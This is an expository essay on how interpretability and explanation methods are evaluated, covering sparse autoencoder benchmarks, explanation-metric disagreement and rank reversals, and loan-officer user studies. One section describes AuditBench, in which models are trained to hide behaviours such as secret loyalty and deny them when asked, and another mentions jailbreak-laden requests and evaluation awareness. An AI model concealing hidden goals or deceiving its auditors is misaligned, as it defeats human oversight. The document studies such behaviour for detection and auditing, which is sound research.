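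In the steering test, the model had to follow ten ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on three qualities: use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any quality makes the whole score zero. The formula therefore penalises an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question.

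For detection, the researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random passage with the concept higher than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Steering, from 0 to 2 | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | 0.615 | Not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
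| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | Not applicable | 0.914 |

Difference in means takes the average activation for passages with the concept and subtracts the average for passages without it. This simple calculation beat the SAEs on both tests and was among the best methods for detection. The result is therefore evidence against SAEs in particular, not against every method that uses a model's activations.

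Choosing sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with the training examples, rather than by their automatic labels, raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that many of the labels were attached to the wrong feature. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' weak results. But the better-chosen features were no better at steering, so a feature that detects a concept well does not necessarily control it.

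Jørgensen and Hansen thought the benchmark was unfair to SAEs. They matched SAE features to the topic tags on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, kept the 50 best matches for each forum, and repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 9B. On several forums, the features steered the model about as well as LoRA had in the original study, but not as well as prompting.

This shows that SAEs can steer much better than the first results implied, but not that they match LoRA. The LoRA scores came from the original 500 concepts, and the new topics seem to have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The method also requires a large set of labelled text, even though one of the main attractions of an SAE is that it doesn't need labels.

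Jørgensen and Hansen call the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to follow prompts. That is a good reason not to judge the science of SAEs by this result, but it makes no difference to the bank's developer, who can type an instruction in a minute. However, users can sometimes get a model to ignore its instructions, and a steering method that resisted such attempts would be useful even with a lower score.

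### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They chose a task that people outside interpretability care about, detecting whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B had a harmful purpose. A bank could use such a detector to flag customers who ask its assistant how to forge a payslip.

Many of the requests contained jailbreaks, which are passages meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a count of the words in it. The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

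The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The researchers expected detectors built from a few SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar requests, because they would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The opposite happened:

- The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the new requests.
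- A detector using a single SAE feature did much worse and could not even fit the training examples.
- Detectors using about 20 features fitted the training examples but did noticeably worse than the probe on the new requests.

Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstructed activations than on the originals, so the SAE must have lost some of the relevant information.

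SAEs did help with one task, finding a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless examples included questions. They corrected the data before running the main comparison. The correction probably improved the linear probe as well, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

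The team gave SAE research a lower priority, citing failures in its own and other studies. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the detection task did not test the main claims for SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE separated a model's concepts perfectly, detectors built from a few of its features might not handle unfamiliar requests much better than ordinary probes. In his view, the experiment tested whether detectors work better on new data when they rely on only a few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. A DeepMind researcher replied that a useful tool should work on tasks people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

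Both points seem right because they concern different questions. The linear probe is the better choice for someone who needs a detector, but the result is less informative about whether SAEs reveal a model's concepts, because nobody knows whether "harmful purpose" is one of those concepts.

Marks prefers tests in which a person uses their understanding of the features. In one such experiment, a classifier guessed people's jobs from short biographies and relied partly on gender. Researchers removed the features that seemed to represent gender, without needing examples labelled by gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that this makes the experiment less impressive but still thinks the approach could help where no such shortcut exists.

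*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared SAE-based detectors with standard ones on many datasets. The SAE-based detectors sometimes did better on a single dataset, but adding them to a collection of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. Simpler methods also did about as well as SAEs at finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data, the task for which the DeepMind team had found SAEs useful.

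Some comparisons have favoured SAEs. In one, they were better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text, when there were few labelled examples. In another, Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. Smith and colleagues consider most of the successes that had clear comparisons to be niche or contrived. Successes on single examples are also easy to find by trying many tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often SAEs would help a developer with a new problem.

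### Scores that a random model can match

Before these tests, researchers mostly judged SAEs by proxy metrics, according to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the same research. One common metric measures how accurately an SAE rebuilds the activations. Another, the automatic interpretability score, resembles forward simulation with a language model in place of a person. The model reads a feature's label and predicts how active the feature will be in new passages. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's actual activations.

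*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied the idea behind Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test for saliency maps to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The researchers trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well on both metrics as SAEs for trained models. A high score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

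An average interpretability score can also hide poor features. Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical SAE in which most features respond only to particular pairs of words, while a few incomprehensible features alone reconstruct the activations. Its average score would be excellent. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data containing features they had planted. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. The figure could be higher or lower for an actual language model, because real activations may differ from the artificial ones.

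These metrics may still be somewhat useful for choosing features. Jørgensen and Hansen cite 2025 work by Wang and colleagues in which more interpretable features tended to be somewhat better for steering. That is a step towards validating the metric for one task, but it wouldn't justify using the metric to choose a tool for auditors. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats interpretability and utility as separate topics.

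### Searching for hidden behaviour

Auditors have a harder job than developers because they may not know what fault they are looking for. Training a linear probe requires examples of the fault, which an auditor with no specific suspicion doesn't have. Sparse autoencoders might be more useful here, since they can reveal features that nobody thought to look for.

*AuditBench* (2026) tests the usefulness of interpretability tools on 56 language models that researchers trained to misbehave. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and does not disclose it when asked. An AI agent tries to discover the behaviour with different sets of tools. Some tools examine the model's internal components, while others use only its answers.

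Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that used only the model's answers. The most effective of these had other language models write a wide variety of prompts for it. The bank's auditor would similarly have software question the assistant in thousands of ways about loans and credit cards before anyone examines its internals.

This is better evidence about auditing than a detection score, because the investigating agent has to find an unknown fault. But the agent may be better at reading conversations than at interpreting internal features, which might not be true of a human specialist. The agent also had much more success with models that researchers had trained to misbehave using invented documents than with those trained using demonstrations. Faults that arise naturally could be easier or harder to find than either kind.

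Methods that use a model's internals have had some practical success. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on whether its Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested, in which simple activation steering worked better than complex methods. Linear probes are another example, but Marks would not count a probe as interpretability when its user wants only the classification. Whether interpretability "beats the baseline" therefore depends partly on whether a probe counts as interpretability or as a baseline.

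### Which papers have to show that they are useful?

Many researchers would reply that they are trying to understand how language models work and have promised nothing to developers or auditors. When that is true, it is a good reply, since a biologist who discovers how a cell repairs its DNA doesn't have to cure a disease in the same paper. Moshkovitz and colleagues also accept this reply.

The reply is weaker when a paper cites the promise of practical benefits to explain why its findings matter. *EIS XIII* (2024) criticizes Anthropic's early work on SAEs on these grounds. It describes the work as useful science that had not yet shown SAEs to be helpful and competitive for finding and fixing faults, and it objects to the way Anthropic promoted the research in the name of safety.

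Readers can usually tell which standard applies from what the paper claims to have shown. Here are some claims that a paper about the bank's assistant might make:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The assistant represents repayment risk as one internal pattern | Changing the pattern has the predicted effects, and the method finds no such pattern in a random model |
| People can understand the assistant's features | People can predict when a feature will be active |
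| Developers can steer the assistant with these features | Steering works better than prompting or extra training, or works where they fail |
| Auditors can find hidden faults with these features | Auditors find more faults than they do from the assistant's answers alone |
| The work may one day make assistants safer | None yet, but the claim is a hope and not a result |

The first claim is scientific and still needs a demanding test, though a user study would add nothing to it. A label that looks right for the ten passages with the highest activation is anecdotal evidence, as is a saliency map that highlights the dog in a photo.

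A single paper can test some of its claims and leave others untested. Jørgensen and Hansen claim that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can steer a model, and they test this by comparing SAE steering with other methods. They also write that their work could be useful for safety auditing and debugging, but they did not test this. Their results support the claim about steering, but not yet the claim about usefulness.

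Researchers disagree about whether tests of usefulness are good for the science. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and would measure its progress on "proxy tasks". These are tasks researchers can test today that stand in for a longer-term safety goal. They differ from proxy metrics, which score the explanation itself.

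*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 post, argues that a team trying both to improve a metric and to understand the model will neglect understanding, and recommends committing to one goal. The risk is real, since a team that wanted only to detect harmful requests could have stopped at the linear probe and learned very little about the model. But the DeepMind team did learn something about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from the same experiment, because it had predicted that they would work better than the probe on unfamiliar requests, and they worked worse.

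## Can results be compared and built on across papers?

Results from different papers are hard to compare, and harder to build on. The field can progress steadily only if readers can tell whether a later method improves on an earlier one in something stakeholders need. Most papers compare their method with others, but which one does best often depends on the metric and on settings the researchers choose. Even a method that clearly does best may not help a user such as a loan officer, because nobody has shown that the metrics reliably predict usefulness.

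### Most papers add another method

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers from six conference meetings. About 475 of them (77%) claimed a new method as their main contribution, and more than 100 (17%) claimed a new evaluation metric. Only 11% claimed to give a formal mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability.

The survey also found that 74% of papers claimed to compare their work with existing methods. The survey question was badly framed because it treated comparing with existing methods and introducing something "completely distinct from existing paradigms" as alternatives, when a paper can do both. A "yes" could also mean anything from a large benchmark to a few heat maps side by side. Still, if 77% of papers propose a method and 74% make comparisons, at least 51% do both, so a lack of comparisons can't be the main problem.

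The same team's other survey covered 34 researchers and practitioners. The 24 who had used feature attribution named 16 different techniques. Eight of the 34 said they had not known which explanation method to choose, and nine had not known how to set its parameters. Respondents could give more than one reason for their choice. Eighteen chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only 10 because it was backed by rigorous research. Choosing the best-documented method is fairly sensible if the published comparisons don't show which one works best.

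### Explanation methods often disagree

The choice matters more because the methods can disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal with two conflicting explanations: a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first and against it in the second.

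The interviewees usually looked at the top five to ten features, so the researchers measured how many of those features two explanations share:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-*k* lists / *k*

Suppose two methods explain the same refusal and list these top five features:

| Position | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt-to-income ratio | Debt-to-income ratio |
| 2 | Credit-card use | Loan amount |
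| 3 | Income | Length of employment |
| 4 | Loan amount | Credit-card use |
| 5 | Loan purpose | Home ownership |

They share three features, so their feature agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts only features in the same position. Only the debt-to-income ratio qualifies, which gives 0.2.

Whether 0.6 is a high score depends on the number of features. With the 21 LendingClub features, two random top-five lists would have an average agreement of 0.24, so 0.6 is well above chance. A dataset on criminal defendants that Krishna and colleagues used has only seven features. Any two lists of five out of seven must share at least three, so 0.6 is the lowest possible score for that dataset, and two random lists would average 0.71.

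Krishna and colleagues compared six popular methods on four datasets. The methods' explanations differed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 features, than on a dataset with seven features. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

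Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. Suppose a model refuses everyone whose debt-to-income ratio is above 40%, and an applicant's ratio is 55%. A gradient-based method measures the effect of a tiny change in her ratio. Such a change wouldn't affect the decision, so the ratio gets a score of zero. SHAP measures the effect of replacing a typical borrower's 20% with her 55%, and gives the ratio a high score. Both scores are accurate, but if the bank labels the chart only "importance", readers can't tell which effect was measured.

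In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as always picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. A trustworthy metric would give them a better way to choose.

### Why wins in separate papers don't add up

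If one paper reports that method X beats method Y, and a later paper reports that method Z beats X, it doesn't follow that Z beats Y. The earlier paper may have used the deletion test on photographs of animals, and the later one the preservation check on chest scans. X could have beaten Y because it suits photographs, and lost to Z because it doesn't suit scans. A bank couldn't learn from either result how Z compares with Y on loan applications.

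Using a metric with the same name doesn't solve the problem. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, list four choices that a researcher makes when running a deletion-style test:

- how many features to remove at each step
- what to replace them with
- how to turn the resulting curve into one score
- how to rescale attributions from different methods.

A test that requires four choices, with three reasonable options for each, would have 81 versions. Some options work only on certain data. Replacing pixels with black, for example, may be acceptable for ordinary photographs but may change nothing in a picture with a black background. Researchers therefore have to adjust the test for each dataset, so scores from different datasets are not on the same scale.

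*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) collected 18 earlier comparisons of image explanations and found that each covered a different, usually small, selection of methods and metrics. Some rated GradCAM well and others badly. None had tested Expected Gradients, a variant of SHAP that did best overall in the paper's own benchmark.

Research on counterfactuals has a similar problem. Stefanowski writes that papers introducing a new counterfactual method generally show that it beats earlier ones on selected metrics, but many of those metrics conflict. For example, the smallest change that would reverse a loan refusal may produce an applicant unlike any real borrower, so a method can score better on size of change by scoring worse on realism. Each paper can then report an improvement without the methods getting better overall. Stefanowski compares this to the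 "illusion of progress" that the statistician David Hand described in research on classifiers.

### How a ranking reverses

In the earlier deletion example, changing a single setting can change which explanation scores better. The researcher blanked each feature by replacing it with the average for all borrowers, and explanation A beat explanation B, with an area of 0.375 against 0.55 (lower is better).

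Now suppose the researcher blurs the features instead. On an image, blurring replaces a pixel with a mixture of the pixels around it. A rough equivalent for a loan is to replace the applicant's figure with the average for people who resemble her in the features that remain. The numbers are again invented:

| Features removed | Output under A | Output under B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
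| 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For A, the area is ¼ × (0.50 + 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 0.6125. For B, it is ¼ × (0.50 + 0.70 + 0.50 + 0.30) = 0.50. B now scores better, although the model, the applicant and both explanations have not changed.

This could happen if A ranks the debt-to-income ratio first. Blanking that figure removes it completely, and the estimated risk falls sharply. Blurring hardly removes it, because people with similar card balances and incomes tend to have similar ratios. B might rank the loan amount first, which is unusually large for someone like her and so is hard to estimate from her other figures.

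The right setting depends on the purpose of the test. Blanking comes closer to showing which figures the model uses, which an auditor checking for age discrimination needs to know. Blurring comes closer to showing which figures give the model information that the others don't, which might interest a developer deciding whether the bank could stop collecting one of them. If a paper reports only that A has "higher faithfulness", readers can't interpret the result because they don't know which setting the paper used.

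### Reversals in published experiments

Wickstrøm and colleagues produced a real reversal with a model that reads handwritten digits. They compared three explanation methods, first replacing the removed pixels with random noise and then blurring them. Lower scores are better:

| Method | With noise | With blur |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Simple gradients | 20.23 | 22.96 |
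| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP, which traces the output back through the network's layers, goes from last place to first. Both kinds of replacement are common, so a paper could report either result without looking unusual.

The researchers then showed how someone could exploit this flexibility. They wrote procedures that search the generally accepted settings for one that raises a chosen method's score, or one that also lowers its rivals' scores. This shows that a team could rig a comparison using only accepted settings, but not that any team has done so.

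Honest researchers could get a similar result by accident. A team might try blurring, find the scores puzzling, switch to noise, and stop there because the results seem sensible now that their own method wins. Suppose three methods are equally good and each setting ranks them at random. If the team tries five settings, its method has a 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%, chance of coming first in at least one. Real settings give related results, so the true chance would be lower, but a win under one setting is still weak evidence when readers don't know how many the team tried.

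Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) had already found such reversals in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using a classifier of small colour photographs. They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector, which ignores the model. When they replaced the most important pixels first, the top method depended on the replacement colour. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient scored best with the average colour, and a version of SHAP scored best with random colours.

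They also removed the *least* important pixels first, in which case a good explanation should keep the model's output high for as long as possible. The edge detector was among the best on this test, and the two methods that had led the earlier tests did badly. Edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of plain colour, such as sky, and the model's output falls little when those areas are removed. A paper that used only this version of the test could therefore rank a filter that uses no information about the model above several real explanation methods.

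Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each metric ranked the methods in the same order from one photograph to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means every photograph gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. The averages over all 10,000 test photographs were still precise, so the overall ranking for a given setting was not just noise. But a loan officer looks at one applicant's chart at a time, and the method with the best average could easily be worse for that applicant.

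The study covered one model and one task, and Tomsett and colleagues say it shows what *can* go wrong, not how often it does. Klein and colleagues provide more evidence on how often, having tested 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics on photographs, 3D scans and 3D shapes. On images, one method designed for transformer networks came first on three of the faithfulness metrics and last on another. For four other methods, only about 27% of cases showed significantly more agreement between metrics than random rankings would.

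Metrics can also conflict on tabular data, the kind a bank uses. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares them on this kind of data, where each feature has a name and a value.

These ranking experiments date from 2019 to 2024, but more recent reviews suggest that the underlying problem remains. Dembinsky and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field still has no standard protocol and no consensus on which metrics to use. *Explainability in Focus*, a report by Stumpf, Teso and Daly on a 2025 seminar, includes a preliminary count by Timo Speith, a philosopher who studies explainable AI. He found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations in 160 publications. Many of the names overlap or mean the same thing, so the number of distinct properties is probably far lower. As a result, two papers may test the same property without their readers noticing, or use one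 name for two different tests.

### Some results do carry over

Klein and colleagues found that rankings of explanation methods usually changed little between datasets or model designs when the type of data stayed the same. A developer who knows that a method did well on one collection of photographs therefore has some reason to try it on another. Some methods also got consistent results. Expected Gradients was usually among the best for faithfulness and stability, while LIME and Kernel SHAP did badly on most measures of faithfulness for images.

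The pattern didn't hold across types of data. LIME and Kernel SHAP did much better on three-dimensional shapes than on photographs, which have more input dimensions. The benchmark didn't cover tables, so its image results don't give a bank reason to reject Kernel SHAP for tabular data.

Klein and colleagues' rankings also depend on averaging over many metrics. Averaging reduces the influence of one odd metric, but it can't show that most of the metrics measure the right thing. Several of the faithfulness metrics are versions of the same deletion test, so they could share its faults.

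Even a benchmark this large can leave a conflict with earlier work unexplained. Two ways of combining noisy estimates had done well in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, but Klein and colleagues, using other tests, found that such techniques did not substantially improve faithfulness. Either the techniques don't help in general or the two teams measured different things. Settling this would require running both kinds of test on the same models and explanations.

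### Shared software and benchmarks

When two teams use the same evaluation code, differences between their scores can't come from one team's programming error. Shared code is available in Quantus, a free library of evaluation metrics, and OpenXAI, a public benchmark with datasets, metrics and leaderboards.

Researchers who use a library still have to choose the settings and interpret the scores. Kares and colleagues used Quantus to compare saliency maps, and they seem to have read one of its scales backwards. Requiring every paper to publish its full settings would take almost no effort and would let others rerun the test. Researchers could also report how the ranking changes under several common settings. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose a similar procedure that ranks methods across many settings instead of relying on one. In the loan example, A and B would each win once and tie, which is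 a fairer summary than either result alone. But someone still has to decide which settings to include, and a team could bias that choice too.

Fixing the data, models and settings in a benchmark goes further, because readers can then tell whether a later method scores better than an earlier one. Klein and colleagues published all their saliency maps and about 378,000 scores, so someone with a new method can compare it with 17 others without rerunning them. But if a loan benchmark fixed blanking as its rule, A would beat B in every paper that used it, and that consistency might make the result look more certain than it is.

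Consistency wouldn't by itself make the result useful to a stakeholder either. Klein and colleagues included three metrics for how simple an explanation is, and the three almost always agreed. But they rated GradCAM's maps as complex, while the researchers thought those maps looked cleaner and more focused than most. The metrics treat every pixel separately, so a compact patch of 500 pixels counts as more complex than 50 dots scattered across the picture. Klein and colleagues recommend developing better metrics or going back to careful user studies.

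### Testing the metrics, or making the methods agree

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) introduced *MetaQuantus*, a tool for testing the metrics themselves. It checks whether a metric gives nearly the same score after a trivial change and a clearly different one after a disruptive change, as a good metric should. This can expose a metric that is mostly noise, even when no one knows the correct explanation.

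Passing a reliability test doesn't make a metric valid. Tomsett and colleagues borrow a principle from psychological testing: a valid measure must be reliable, but a reliable one may still measure the wrong thing. For example, the words in an explanation can be counted reliably, but the count doesn't show whether the explanation is true. Reliability tests are therefore best used to eliminate metrics before anyone spends money checking them against people's performance.

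*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead changes the model, training it both to predict accurately and to make explanation methods agree. A bank using this procedure would see fewer conflicting charts, but the explanations could agree and still be wrong. The procedure also doesn't show which method was right about the original model, because it produces a different model. It could still be worthwhile if the new model is really easier to explain and predicts defaults just as well, and a study with loan officers could test that.

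### A checklist for papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist of five questions for papers on explanation methods. A paper on the bank's chart could answer them as follows:

| Question | A satisfactory answer |
|---|---|
| Does the paper define its goal precisely? | The chart shows how far each feature moves the applicant's estimated risk from a typical borrower's |
| Could an experiment prove the claims wrong? | The paper claims that officers lose less money with the chart, not that the chart is "intuitive" |
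| Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal? | Replacing features with typical values changes the estimate as the chart implies |
| Does it describe a concrete use? | Loan officers use the chart to review borderline applications |
| Did people test it in its intended setting? | Practising officers decided real applications with and without it |

Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that no single paper might satisfy all five, but they cite existing work that satisfies each one. They want reviewers to count a well-defined problem or a well-designed evaluation as a contribution in its own right, which would give researchers a reason to do this work.

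The checklist would do a lot to make research relevant to stakeholders, but less to make papers comparable. One team could show that its chart reduces losses at an American lender, and another that its counterfactuals save officers time at a British one. Both papers could satisfy all five points, and a bank still couldn't tell which method to buy. Papers would be easier to compare if a sixth point required them to test the best earlier method and a simple alternative on the same task with the same settings.

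The same paper also proposes "task-grounded" evaluation, in which researchers check a metric against people's performance on a specific task before relying on it. This could settle choices that currently have no right answer. If officers do better with the explanations that score best under blanking than with those that score best under blurring, the bank has a good reason to use blanking for that task, even if blurring would suit an auditor's task better.

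Moshkovitz and colleagues think practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics are relevant to their work. Only 12 of the 34 people they surveyed had used a quantitative metric to check whether explanations were correct, but the researchers didn't ask the other 22 why they hadn't. Some may have doubted the metrics, and others may have lacked time or not known the metrics existed.

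User studies also need common designs, since few of them share an evaluation framework. The 2025 seminar that Stumpf and colleagues describe aimed to develop reusable experiment designs. Its recommendations include measuring both how well people think they understand a system and how well they actually do. At the seminar, Nava Tintarev, who studies explanations in recommender systems, said there are still few replication studies. Reusable designs would make replication easier, but researchers would also need somewhere to publish the results.

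### Do methods have to wait for theory?

Some researchers would object that it is too early to ask for theory. Deep learning advanced through trial and error, and its theory still lags behind practice. Waiting for a formal account of why neural networks work would have delayed the field by years. Many current explanation methods may also be dead ends, and careful definitions built around them would then be wasted.

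Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress. Researchers could check whether a new image classifier made fewer mistakes on the same test photographs, so they could keep what worked without understanding why. Explanation methods have no equivalent signal, and producing more of them doesn't create one.

That reply is convincing, but it supports shared tests more than formal definitions. A bank can measure whether officers lose less money without first agreeing on what an explanation is. So the survey's finding that 11% of papers give a formal definition may be its least worrying figure. AxBench scored sparse autoencoders and simpler methods on the same steering and detection tasks, and its results show that a common test can quickly expose a weakness even when the theory is unsettled.

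Definitions matter more when a paper claims that an explanation is *correct*. The gradient and SHAP scores for the applicant with a 55% debt-to-income ratio differ because the methods define influence differently. Researchers can't test which scores are more faithful until someone states what the scores are supposed to mean.

### One benchmark can't serve everyone

Another objection is that explanations have too many uses for a single benchmark. Stefanowski describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of animal photographs from three methods. ProtoPNet won overall, with 1,045 points against 763 for ACE. But people with no experience of explanation methods preferred ACE, so a leaderboard based on everyone's votes would have ranked the wrong method first for them. The survey measured only preferences, but performance could vary between groups in the same way.

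Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that no universal benchmark would work, although they list as an open question what the "ImageNet" of explainability would be. The objection to a universal benchmark is a good reason to have several, each for different users. A benchmark for auditors could contain models with planted discrimination and measure how much of it people find. One for loan officers could use old applications with known outcomes and measure the money lost. The two might rank the same methods in opposite orders, and each ranking could be right for its users.

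Such benchmarks are harder to run than ImageNet because a later team can download the same loan data but can't recruit the same loan officers. Using the same comparison group in every study partly solves this. For example, every study of loan explanations could include officers who see only the model's score. If one study finds that chart X reduces regret (the share of possible revenue lost) by 1.5 percentage points compared with the score alone, and a later study finds that chart Y reduces it by 2.5 points, the difference suggests that Y is better by 1 point.

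Comparing results across studies also increases the uncertainty. With 60 officers per group, as in the earlier design, each result has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The margin for the difference between the studies is √(1.2² + 1.2²), or about 1.7 points, so a 1-point advantage could easily be chance. The comparison is also valid only if the officers and loans in the two studies are similar enough for each chart to have the same effect in both. Testing X and Y in the same study removes that requirement and brings the margin back to about 1.2 points, but the later study would need another 60 officers.
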